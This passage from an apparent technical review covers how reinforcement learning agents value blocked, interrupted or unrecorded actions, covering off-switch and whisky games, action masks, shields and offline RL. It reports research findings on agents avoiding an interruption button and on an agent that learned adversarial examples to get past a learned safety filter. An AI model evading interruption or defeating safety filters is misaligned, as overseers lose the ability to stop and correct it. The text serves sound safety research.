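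Every algorithm got one game right and the other wrong. In both games, something replaces the agent's later moves. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value those moves as if they would take effect. In Off-Switch, they assume a straight walk through the interruption cell to the goal, which makes the button an unnecessary detour. In Whisky-Gold, they assume a straight walk from the flask to the gold, so the whisky simply adds 5 to the return. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy take account of the replaced moves in both games, so the button is worth the detour and drinking the whisky lowers the expected return.

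The algorithm can't distinguish the off switch, a legitimate safety measure, from the whisky, which damages the agent's policy. The designer can make this distinction by choosing which action to record. If the data after drinking contain the moves the agent selected, stumbling is treated as part of the environment, where selecting "right" while drunk often leads somewhere else. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, and it would still ignore the off switch if the data there contained the executed moves. This works only if the modification depends only on the current state and the policy's action probabilities in that state. It wouldn't work in Simulation-Oversight, where the supervisor looks at what the agent would do in other states.

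Leike and colleagues had already found the same pattern with neural networks. They trained Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, though Rainbow's result required changing its code to record the move the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. Rainbow drank the whisky, but avoided it when they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's.

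Rainbow also had to use one-step updates, because with three-step updates it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step update adds up the rewards from several executed moves, so the estimate directly includes the reward lost to stumbling around.

An algorithm's behavior here depends on whether the target of its update uses the executed actions. Leike and colleagues attributed the pattern to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

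It is less clear how policy-gradient methods respond when their actions are modified. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one further test, a one-step game with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The modification favours actions that the policy is unlikely to select. An agent that always selects the best action ends up taking it only 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time, for an average reward of −0.46. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to do this. The evolution strategy learned to select the worst action 65% of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all the methods tested. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

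In this game every action takes effect regularly, so a table-based agent can learn all three payoffs correctly. It can still lose money because it hasn't learned what happens when it selects an action, which can differ from what the action itself does.

### Learning that an action is refused

Rejections usually have the opposite result, where the agent learns what happens when it selects the action but not what the action would do if carried out. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, studied deep Q-learning in environments that reject forbidden actions. When an action is rejected, the agent receives a reward of 0 and stays in the same state, just as if the action had no effect. The target for the action's value is therefore γ times the value of the best action in that state.

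This value is correct for the attempt, and it is why the robot in the hall would value trying the door at 9 when working is worth 10. But researchers usually set γ between 0.99 and 0.999. If the best permitted action is worth 10, a forbidden one is then worth between 9.9 and 9.99. A neural network needs a lot of data to learn such a small difference, and the agent keeps trying forbidden actions in the meantime.

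Seurin and colleagues added a second term, the frontier loss, to the training objective. It pushes the value of a forbidden action below the values of all the permitted actions in that state, by a margin of 0.1. The agent rarely sees the same state twice, so it can't look up which actions are permitted there. A second network learns to predict this from the actions the environment has accepted or rejected so far.

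One test of the frontier loss used a maze with 15 actions, only 3 of which worked in any given room. The room's colour showed which ones. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit 20% of the time. It often learned the right actions for one room but kept trying forbidden ones in the others. With the frontier loss, the agent tried fewer forbidden actions and found a near-optimal policy. In a text-based game with 46 commands, ordinary deep Q-learning solved the game about half the time, and the frontier loss again helped. These results come from five random seeds for the maze and nine for the text game.

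The agent learns here that the environment blocks an action, and it can predict blocks in rooms it hasn't seen, but it doesn't learn what the action would do if it were allowed. The frontier loss would push the value of trying the door below that of working, whether the room's reward is 3 or nothing. Seurin and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the best policy never selects an action that leaves the agent where it was. That is true as long as the block stands. If someone removed the block, the low value would remain and discourage the robot from trying the door.

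A penalty for invalid actions, like the ones Huang and Ontañón tested, has the same limitation. It lowers the value the agent learns for the attempt, which makes the attempt easier to distinguish from permitted actions, but the designer chose the size of the penalty. If a robot learns to value an attempt at 4 because of a penalty of 5, that value reflects the penalty and not what the action would have led to if it had been allowed.

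With a fixed mask, the agent never attempts the masked action, so it sees neither a result nor a refusal. In *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) have the agent learn the mask instead. Their method is for actions that have no effect in a given state, such as dropping an object the agent isn't holding. The program compares the state before and after each action. A classifier learns from these comparisons to predict whether an action will change anything, and the program masks the action if the predicted probability of a change is below 0.5.

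This is easier than learning the action's value because the answer is visible immediately, whereas rewards may come much later. It also doesn't depend on the task, so the agent can reuse the classifier when the rewards change. But the classifier will make mistakes, and if the mask blocks a useful action, the agent can't try it and find out that it is useful. Ardon and colleagues therefore have the program sometimes ignore the mask, so that the agent still tries masked actions.

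Their agent learns whether an action has any effect, but only if the action is executed. If the environment rejected every attempt to open the door, the state would stay the same, and the classifier would classify opening the door as having no effect. Ignoring the mask wouldn't help, because the environment would still reject the action.

### Shields and learned filters

A shield is a safety check that restricts the agent to actions the shield classifies as safe. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) distinguishes preemptive shields (masks, in this report's terms) from post-posed shields (overrides).

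Their shield is post-posed and credits the reward to the action that took effect. They compared it with an earlier type by Alshiekh and colleagues, which works out the safe states in advance and credits the reward to the action the agent originally chose. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their agent learned the task in 200 episodes, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent hadn't learned it after 500. The agent with the earlier shield did better at first but learned more slowly and ended up with a worse policy.

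In a driving task, the agent with the earlier shield kept the car on the road but often let it drift very close to the edge. Politowicz and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on the shield and hadn't learned the consequences of its actions. The agent also failed to solve the video game FlappyBird, although the shield blocked every action defined as unsafe.

The crutch explanation makes sense given how the earlier shield assigns credit. If an override makes the robot work whenever it selects the door, and the reward is credited to the door, the door's value will converge to 10, the same as working. The robot then has no reason to stop selecting the door, and might well walk through it if someone removed the override. Crediting the executed action avoids this error but leaves the robot with no data about the door.

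The experiments don't show how much of the difference is due to credit assignment, because the two shields also differed in how they decided what was safe, and the earlier one needed a simplified version of the driving task with five steering actions. Politowicz and colleagues assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. Under that assumption, the designer already knows that the blocked actions are bad, and the agent loses nothing by never trying them. The assumption wouldn't hold for the door, which might be the best action in the hall.

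Even a correct shield checks only one action at a time. A car can be moving so fast that no permitted action will keep it on the road, so the agent still has to learn which permitted actions lead to such situations.

When a trained model blocks an agent's actions, the agent may learn how to get past it. In *Trial without Error*, a paper on human intervention in reinforcement learning, Saunders and colleagues used a learned filter to stop unsafe actions. Langlois and Everitt report that the agent learned to defeat the filter with adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. The agent had found conditions under which the filter lets through actions it would otherwise block. Once an action gets through, the agent can learn its consequences by experiencing them.

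## Can an agent learn an action's value by observation instead of trial?

Suppose a second robot works in an identical hall where nobody has blocked the door. It records opening the door for a reward of 0, then taking a step in the room for a reward of 3. Q-learning is off-policy, so the first robot can update on these records as if they were its own. With repeated updates, its entry for the door rises to 27. One record of each step is enough because nothing in the hall is random.

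In records from real systems, rewards vary from case to case, and the agent that produced the records chose some actions much more often than others. To estimate how a different policy would have done, the learner has to correct for those choices.

### Importance weighting

The standard correction is easiest to see in one-step problems, such as a website choosing which product to recommend to each visitor. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the estimate as

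V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

The sum runs over n recorded cases. In case i, the agent took action aᵢ in situation xᵢ and received reward rᵢ. The logging policy π₀ produced the records, and the estimate is for the target policy π. A reward counts for more if the target policy would take the action that led to it more often than the logging policy did.

Suppose the logging policy took an action in 1% of 10,000 cases, and the target policy always takes it. Importance sampling gives those 100 cases a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and the other 9,900 a weight of 0, so the estimate is the average reward over the 100 cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average is at most 0.05, compared with at most 0.005 if all 10,000 cases could be used.

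If the logging policy never took the action, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. But no record contains the action, so the program never performs the division and still returns a number. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that if the log contains only actions the target policy would never take, the estimate is exactly 0, with zero variance.

The estimate is therefore reliable only if the logging policy gives a positive probability to every action that the target policy might take in the same situation, a condition known as coverage, support, overlap or positivity. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that without coverage, the estimate is wrong on average by exactly the reward that the target policy would have earned from actions the logging policy never takes. The estimate counts these missing actions as worth 0, which is cautious only if rewards are positive.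 In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes missing actions 60% of the time and they all earn −1, its estimate omits −0.6 and comes to −0.1, the same as the good policy's, and even unlimited data would not distinguish the two.

The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of ten recorded actions, the sequence gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such sequences can dominate the estimate.

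Records often lack an action for the same reason the agent is prevented from trying it. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) notes that logs can lack certain actions because of eligibility rules and safety constraints, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients. If the second robot had worked under the same block as the first, its records would not help with the door.

### Bounds without coverage

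Records that lack an action can still narrow the range of a policy's possible value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target policy takes an unseen action 30% of the time. If the policy's other actions contribute 0.4 to its average reward, the unseen action adds between 0 and 0.3, so the policy's one-step value is between 0.4 and 0.7. More records without that action would make the 0.4 more precise, but the interval would still be 0.3 wide. The unseen action itself could still be worth anything from 0 to 1.

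Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, treat such intervals as a case of the bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. An interval can be enough to choose between two policies. If the current policy earns 0.35, the target policy is better whatever the unseen action is worth. If the current policy earns 0.5, the target policy may still be better, but the records can't show it. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves a general version of this for sequences of actions with nonnegative rewards. Certifying an improvement requires assuming that everything after an unrecorded action earns 0, so some real improvements can't be certified.

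Narrower bounds require further assumptions. Khan and colleagues assume that an action's average reward differs between two situations by at most L times the distance between them. If L is 1 and an action earns 0.8 on average in one situation, its average reward in a situation at distance 0.1 must be between 0.7 and 0.9, even if nobody has tried it there.

They tested this on a dataset of 1,299 yeast proteins with four possible labels, where choosing the right label earned a reward of 1. The logging policy never chose a label that the target policy gave a probability below 5%. With L = 1, the data contradicted the assumption once the samples reached 3,000 cases. With L between 3 and 5, the data never contradicted it, and with 10,000 cases the intervals contained the true value (within 0.01) in 96.9% to 98.4% of runs. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it allows a difference of 0.2 in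 one measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change the expected reward from 0 to 1.

The data can show that L is too small only where the logging policy took the action. The method also needs some situations in which the action was allowed. If every door in every hall has always been blocked, the method has no nearby case to compare this door with.

Tamano uses earlier situations instead. Suppose a clinic never gives a drug to patients whose blood pressure is high today. Some patients who had high blood pressure last month have normal blood pressure now, and some of them get the drug. Weights based on the probability of treatment given last month's reading therefore avoid division by zero. The estimate also uses a model that predicts rewards. It is correct on average if, among patients with the same reading last month and the same treatment, the model's error doesn't depend on today's reading.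 Nobody can check this condition for patients with high blood pressure today, because none of them got the drug.

### Why offline reinforcement learning overvalues unseen actions

Offline reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions, with a neural network in place of the table. The network gives a value for every action, including those that never appear in the data, and the values for those missing actions can be wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

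The maximum in the Q-learning update causes overestimation even when the network's estimates are not too high on average. Suppose a state has ten unseen actions, each truly worth 10, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The estimates average 10, but the highest of the ten averages about 13.1. The update multiplies the highest estimate by γ and passes it back to the previous state. With γ = 0.9, that state's value comes out about 2.8 too high on average, and the next update passes the error further back.

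An agent that can act corrects an overestimated action value by trying the action. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even help, because they lead the agent to explore. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't correct them by trial.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic method. In one experiment, two agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, an agent trained on data from an expert. The agent soon preferred actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

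The problem also occurs without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different environment, in which each unseen action ends the interaction and gives its own initial value as the reward. If the robot's initial value for opening the door is 50, that environment is a hall where opening the door gives a reward of 50 and ends the interaction. This is why the robot in the earlier example came to value working at 46.

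### Remedies that avoid unseen actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which changes only the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over actions a′ recorded in s′

The robot's entry for the door stays at 50, but it no longer affects the entry for working, which settles at the correct value of 10. The method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions if the environment has no randomness and the data is recorded as unbroken sequences. The neural version trains a second network to propose actions similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On every task in the experiments, it matched or beat the policy that had produced the data.

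Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers the values of unseen actions instead. In the simplest version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe, training minimizes the usual prediction error on recorded actions plus a penalty. The penalty is a weight α times the average value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ. For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

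Q(s, a) = target − α μ(a | s) / π̂(a | s)

where π̂ is the share of the data in which the agent took a in s. If an action makes up 10% of μ and 1% of the data, its value falls by 10α. If the data never contain the action, no prediction error holds its value up, and the penalty pushes it down for as long as training continues. The proof that CQL never overestimates assumes that the data contain every action. *RankQ* (2026) names this unlimited pessimism as one of the method's main faults.

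A second version of CQL, which also raises the values of recorded actions, often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. This is good evidence that CQL chooses well among recorded actions, but not that its values for other actions are accurate. An estimate of −100 for the door would be a valid lower bound whether the reward in the room is 3 or 0. Both remedies keep the agent away from unseen actions but don't teach it those actions' values.

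Researchers then tried to make the methods less pessimistic. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had warned that CQL tends to underestimate values too much. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) separates unseen actions whose values are easy to estimate from those that are hard to estimate, which makes the results less conservative. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) divides unseen actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. In a check on 10,000 recorded states, the actions it classed as beneficial had higher predicted values, but the predictions came from the network the method had trained, and nobody had tried the actions to check them.

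The basic approach has changed little. According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, exclude unseen actions from the update target, or lower the predicted values of those actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation as the central difficulty and updates from actions with less uncertain estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general principle as subtracting a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a large penalty where data are scarce, and then choosing the action with the highest remaining value. The theoretical guarantee requires the data to cover the states and actions that the best policy visits, so it doesn't apply if the best policy opens the door and the data don't include that action.

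Several recent methods, including *RankQ* and *SMAC*, train offline first and then let the agent continue learning by acting. Earlier, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, proposed learning about the recorded actions from the log and exploring only the missing ones. These approaches are sensible when an action is not yet allowed, but they don't help if the agent will never be allowed to try it.

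### Seeing an action's payoff without taking it

Besides records, an agent can use other sources of evidence about actions it hasn't taken. For example, an investor who puts all her money into one stock can still read the prices of the others at the end of the day. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) studies repeated games of this kind. In each round, a player picks an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which the environment has set in advance. The player knows a graph that has an arrow from one action to another if playing the first reveals the loss of the second. An arrow from an action to itself means that playing the action reveals its own loss.

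The algorithm estimates each action's loss by importance weighting. It divides the observed loss by the probability of seeing that loss, which is the total probability of all the actions that reveal it. An action's own probability can therefore be 0, as long as the player sometimes plays another action that reveals its loss.

Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Alon and colleagues show that how fast the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds T depends on which of three classes the graph belongs to.

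| Graph | Condition | Growth of regret | Scale at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Each action reveals its own loss, or all the other actions reveal it | √(AT) | 1,000 |
| Weakly observable | Some action reveals each loss, but the stronger condition fails for at least one | D^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Unobservable | No action reveals the loss of at least one | T | 1,000,000 |

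A is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them, and D is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable ones. The rates leave out logarithmic factors, and the last column also leaves out constants and sets A and D to 1. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) gives a more efficient algorithm for the weakly observable class, with the same dependence on T.

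The exponent 2/3 arises because the player must accept losses to get information. In one of the games that Alon and colleagues describe, a special action always has a loss of 1 and reveals every action's loss, while the other actions reveal nothing, not even their own losses. If a player uses the special action in k of the T rounds, its estimates are off by about 1/√k, which adds about T/√k to its total loss over the remaining rounds. With a million rounds, using the special action 10,000 times adds about 10,000 to the total loss, and the remaining errors add about another 10,000. Using it much more or much less often makes the total loss higher.

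Alon and colleagues allow the player to play every action, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a blocked one. But the graph still shows whether the player can learn the blocked action's loss. Arrows to it from itself or from other blocked actions are useless, because the player can't play those actions. If every permitted action reveals the loss, the player learns it whichever one it plays. If only some do, the player has to play those often enough, and may incur extra loss each time. If none does, the blocked action is unobservable, even if playing it would reveal its loss.

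If the blocked action is better than every permitted one by 0.1 per round, a player who knows this still suffers regret of 0.1 per round relative to it. If regret is measured only against permitted actions, the player doesn't need to know the blocked action's loss, except where it helps predict the others. So for an action that the player can see but not play, the classification indicates how hard its value is to learn, but the regret rates no longer apply without modification.

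The robot could learn the door's value this way if the door had a window through which it could see a meter showing the reward per step it would receive inside. Looking would take one step and earn nothing, so the robot would forgo a reward of 1. It could then value the door correctly at 27 or 0 without opening it.

### When another agent's result transfers

The robot is unlikely to have a meter that shows its own reward. More often, it would see what happens to another robot in the room and have to decide whether the same thing would happen to it.

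In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2011) study an observer that watches a more experienced agent, the mentor. The observer sees the mentor move from state to state but doesn't see its actions or rewards. It assumes that one of its own actions would produce each move it sees. It calculates values with its own reward function, which it already knows for every state, so the mentor can have different goals. In a maze with a 133-step solution, the observer had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, while an agent learning alone took about 200,000.

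In the hall, this method would teach the robot that the door leads to the room. But the robot doesn't know the reward for entering the room, so it would also need to see the mentor's rewards and assume that its own would be the same.

The mentor may be physically able to do things the observer can't. Price and Boutilier found that the observer may then greatly overvalue a state and keep returning to it, looking for an action it doesn't have. Their solution is a feasibility test, in which the observer compares the mentor's movements in a state with the results of each of its own actions, and ignores the mentor in that state if none match. Until the observer has enough trials of its own, it assumes that it can do what the mentor does.

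A block interferes with this test. If an override makes the robot work whenever it selects the door, and the data record the executed action, the robot never collects a trial of the door and keeps assuming that it could follow the mentor. If the environment instead rejects the attempt, and the data record that the robot selected the door, the robot will conclude that it can't do what the mentor did. This is correct while the block is in place, but the robot may be physically able to do it.

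When an observer can't copy a mentor's move, Price and Boutilier have it search for a short detour back to the mentor's path. If the hall had a second, permitted way into the room, the robot could use it to learn the room's reward, then calculate the value of going through the blocked door. A designer who blocked the door to keep the robot out of the room would probably not want it to use the second way in.

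Differences in skill matter because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the mentor is skilled at the work in the room and earns 3 per step there, while the robot would earn only 1. The door is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the robot, less than the 10 it gets for staying in the hall. The mentor's records correctly show that the door is worth 27 to the mentor. If the robot could ask the mentor questions while learning, the mentor might point out the difference, but the robot can't question a fixed record.

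Hidden circumstances are harder to detect. Suppose the room gives a reward of 3 per step in half of all halls and nothing in the others. The mentor has a warning light that shows which kind of hall it is in, and it opens the door only when the light is on. If the records leave out the light, every opening leads to a reward of 3 per step, and opening the door appears to be worth 27. For a robot without a light in a randomly chosen hall, it is worth 13.5. Collecting more of these records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

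Importance weighting doesn't fix this, because it is valid only if the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the choice and the reward. Tamano states this assumption, known as unconfoundedness, separately from coverage. Causal models can sometimes correct for unrecorded influences, but they require their own assumptions.

Recording the light would solve the problem of the hidden circumstance, and the robot could learn that opening the door is worth 27 when the light is on. But the mentor never opens the door when the light is off, so the records would contain no evidence of what opening it is worth then. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) reports the same trade-off in real data, where including more circumstances in the records makes it harder to find every action in every combination of them.

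## Can a model predict the result of a blocked action?

Even if nobody has a record of the door opening, the robot may be able to work out the door's value from things it has learned separately. The value of taking action a in state s has three parts:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Only R and P depend on the action, so the agent can learn V(s′) however it reaches s′.

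Suppose a caretaker sometimes carries the robot into the room, leaves it there for a while and carries it back. From the rewards it receives there, the robot learns that staying in the room is worth 30. (It has to leave out the steps on which the caretaker moves it, or it would learn the value of a room that people keep taking it out of.) If the robot also knows that the door always leads to the room and that opening it gives no reward, it can calculate the door's value:

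0 + 0.9 × 1 × 30 = 27

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no estimator can tell the two halls apart, because that proof assumed the robot never spends a step in the room.

However, the caretaker's visits don't show that the door leads to the room. Suppose the robot believes with probability p that it does, and that otherwise the door is jammed and trying it would waste a step. The door's value is then 0.9 × [30p + 10(1 − p)] = 9 + 18p, which ranges from 9 to 27. The robot should prefer the door to working if p is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. Further visits to the room don't change p. The robot also needs to know the immediate reward. If opening the door set off an alarm with a reward of −5, the door's value at p = 1 would be 22 instead of 27.

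Learning a model doesn't by itself fill these gaps. A model-based agent estimates P and R from actions it has executed, so its model, like a Q-table, has no data on the door. But a model needs less information to fill the gaps. Somebody could tell the robot where the door leads, or it could watch another robot go through. It could then keep the door's value up to date without further information about the door. If the room's reward fell to 2 per step, the robot would learn this on the caretaker's next visit and lower the door's value to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

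### Generalizing from other actions

The robot might also have opened other doors and expect this one to work the same way. To see when this kind of inference is valid, suppose a machine has two switches, and an agent may flip either one but not both. Two features describe each action, one for each switch. Flipping only the first switch is the action (1, 0) and is worth 2. Flipping only the second is (0, 1) and is worth 3. If values are linear in the features, then

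Q(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the two results give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The blocked action (1, 1) is therefore worth 5.

Now suppose flipping both switches also starts a motor that neither switch starts alone. The blocked action's features become (1, 1, 1), and its value is 5 + w₃. The third feature is 0 for both permitted actions, so their results fit any value of w₃, whether 0 or −100. Many programs choose the smallest weights that fit the data. Such a program would set w₃ to 0 and return 5, with no sign that part of the answer is a guess.

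In a linear model, the value of a blocked action is identifiable if its features are a weighted sum of the features of actions the agent has tried. The same weights determine how errors in the tried actions' estimated values affect the estimate for the blocked action. If actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have estimated values of 2 and 3, with independent standard errors of 0.1, the estimate for a blocked action with features (1, 1) is 5, with a standard error of about 0.14. For a blocked action with features (10, 10), the standard error would be about 1.4.

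The prediction for flipping both switches depends heavily on the assumption of linearity. The formula has no constant term, so it implies that flipping neither switch is worth 0. If doing nothing is actually worth 1, the switches add 1 and 2 to that, and flipping both is worth 4. The switches might also interact, as two medicines can each help a patient but do harm together. An interaction adds a term w₁₂x₁x₂ to the formula. Because x₁x₂ is 0 for every permitted action, it behaves exactly like the unknown third feature, and no amount of data on single switches is enough to estimate w₁₂.

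### How learned models handle unfamiliar combinations

A world model, often a neural network, predicts how the environment will change after a given action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants. Every state feature and action in the variants had appeared in training, but their combinations were rare or absent. For example, the agent pushes a block to a target in the task Push-T but has to move around the block in the variant Avoid-T.

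Some models had to interpret images, while others received the objects' true positions. The models given true positions planned about as well as before, or better, in variants that only required free movement. They did consistently worse in variants that involved contact with objects, where their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

This is roughly what one would expect from the switches. In free space, a movement has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn the effect in one place and reuse it in another. But when the agent touches a block, the result of a push depends on the block's position and orientation.

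Nam and colleagues also found signs that models don't fully use the action. Experts in Push-T normally approach the block before pushing it, so a model can often predict the next position without using the action. When the researchers replaced the recorded action with others, the predictions changed less where the experts' goal had strongly constrained their behaviour. They note that this lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily make a prediction wrong.

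In the extreme case where a robot has only ever worked in the hall, a model that ignored the action would fit all of the robot's data perfectly. That model would predict that opening the door gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot in the hall, so it would assign opening the door a value of 10 whatever was behind it.

Nam and colleagues describe one condition under which a model can handle new combinations. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, those inputs can all be familiar even when the whole situation is new. For example, whether a door opens may depend on its handle and lock but not on where the boxes in the hall are. A robot that has opened similar doors could then predict whether this one will open, even with the boxes in new places, provided it has learned the right mechanism.

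Other recent models produce plausible videos of unfamiliar actions. *UniAction* (2026) presents a video model trained on clips that each contain one type of action: a force, a camera movement, a hand pose or a robot pose. The model generated three long videos that combined these types, much like predicting the result of (1, 1) after seeing only (1, 0) and (0, 1). But an image generator made the opening frames, so there is no real footage of what happened next to compare the videos with.

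*ShadowDancer* (2026) tested actions that were missing from the training data, including a sword attack added to a game after training. The model reproduced the swing on a map it hadn't seen, but only after receiving a recording of the swing. This is learning by observation, so it wouldn't help with an action that nobody has performed.

An action may also be blocked in some places but not in others. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a world model that learns mostly from videos without action labels. In a test of whether the effects of actions carry over to new scenarios, its scores for how closely predicted images match real ones were 76% and 80% of those of a model trained with all the labels. This is encouraging for a robot that can't open one locked cupboard but has opened other doors in the house, though image similarity is an indirect measure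 of how well a model predicts an action's effects. That robot is in a much better position than one that has never opened anything.

### Do capable agents already have an accurate model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that seems to support a more optimistic view. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking a particular action there. For every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show that the agent's policy then contains enough information to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

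√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and at most about 0.01 when n = 5,001.

The probability is estimated by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent might have to take an action 50 times and choose whether to aim for a certain state to follow at most 20 times or more than 20 times. Repeating this with numbers other than 20 would narrow down the probability that the action leads to that state. The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

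The theorem that a capable agent must have an accurate model of its actions does not show that the agent knows what a blocked action would do. It assumes that the agent is competent at goals that can include the blocked action. While the block is in place, no agent can achieve the goal "open the door and enter the room", so the best possible probability of success is 0 and the robot meets the standard whatever it believes about the door. If the standard instead refers to the hall without the block, the robot would need the right information about the door to meet it.

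A robot without this information would follow the same policy whether the door led to the room or to a cupboard, so it couldn't be reliably competent in both cases. The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge of the transitions, but it doesn't give a way to acquire that knowledge without a trial.

The theorem covers transition probabilities but not rewards, and it assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if the environment includes a room with no way out. Its guarantee is also weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents, but it still infers the model from the agent's ability to achieve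 goals.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered models that were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the method can work when its assumptions don't hold. However, the agents learned from data collected by a random policy, which takes every action, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn about an action that is missing from its data.

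### Inaccurate values for actions the agent doesn't choose

An agent can also perform well while being wrong about the actions it rejects. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) compares standard deep Q-learning with robust training, which aims to stop small disturbances in the agent's observations from changing its choice of action. Korkmaz forced trained agents to take their second-ranked or lowest-ranked action in a random fraction of states and measured how much their scores fell in three Atari games. If an agent's action values are accurate, taking the second-ranked action should lower the score less than taking the lowest-ranked one.

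The results below are averages over all fractions of states, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a drop to the lowest possible score.

| Game | Training | Loss from second-ranked action | Loss from lowest-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
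| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In every game, the action that the robustly trained agents ranked worst did less damage than the one they ranked second-best. These agents also overestimated the value of their preferred actions, although they scored about as well as the standard agents when nothing interfered with them. Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, reports similar problems with another robust method.

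An example from Korkmaz shows how a robustness penalty can distort action values while keeping the actions in the right order. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.005 and 0. A slight disturbance in the observation could make the second look better. Estimating the values as 0.8 and 0.7 would preserve their order and widen the gap, making the choice more robust, but the better action's estimate would be 160 times its true value. The penalty encourages a stable first choice and doesn't require accurate values for the other actions.

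Korkmaz concludes that standard reinforcement learning naturally learns accurate values for unchosen actions. The evidence is fairly good in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but in Freeway the difference between 0.302 and 0.311 is within the margin of error. More importantly, the agents could try all of these actions during training. If training can distort the values of permitted actions without hurting performance, then performing well is weak evidence that an agent has learned the right value for a blocked action.

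### Observing an action and imposing it

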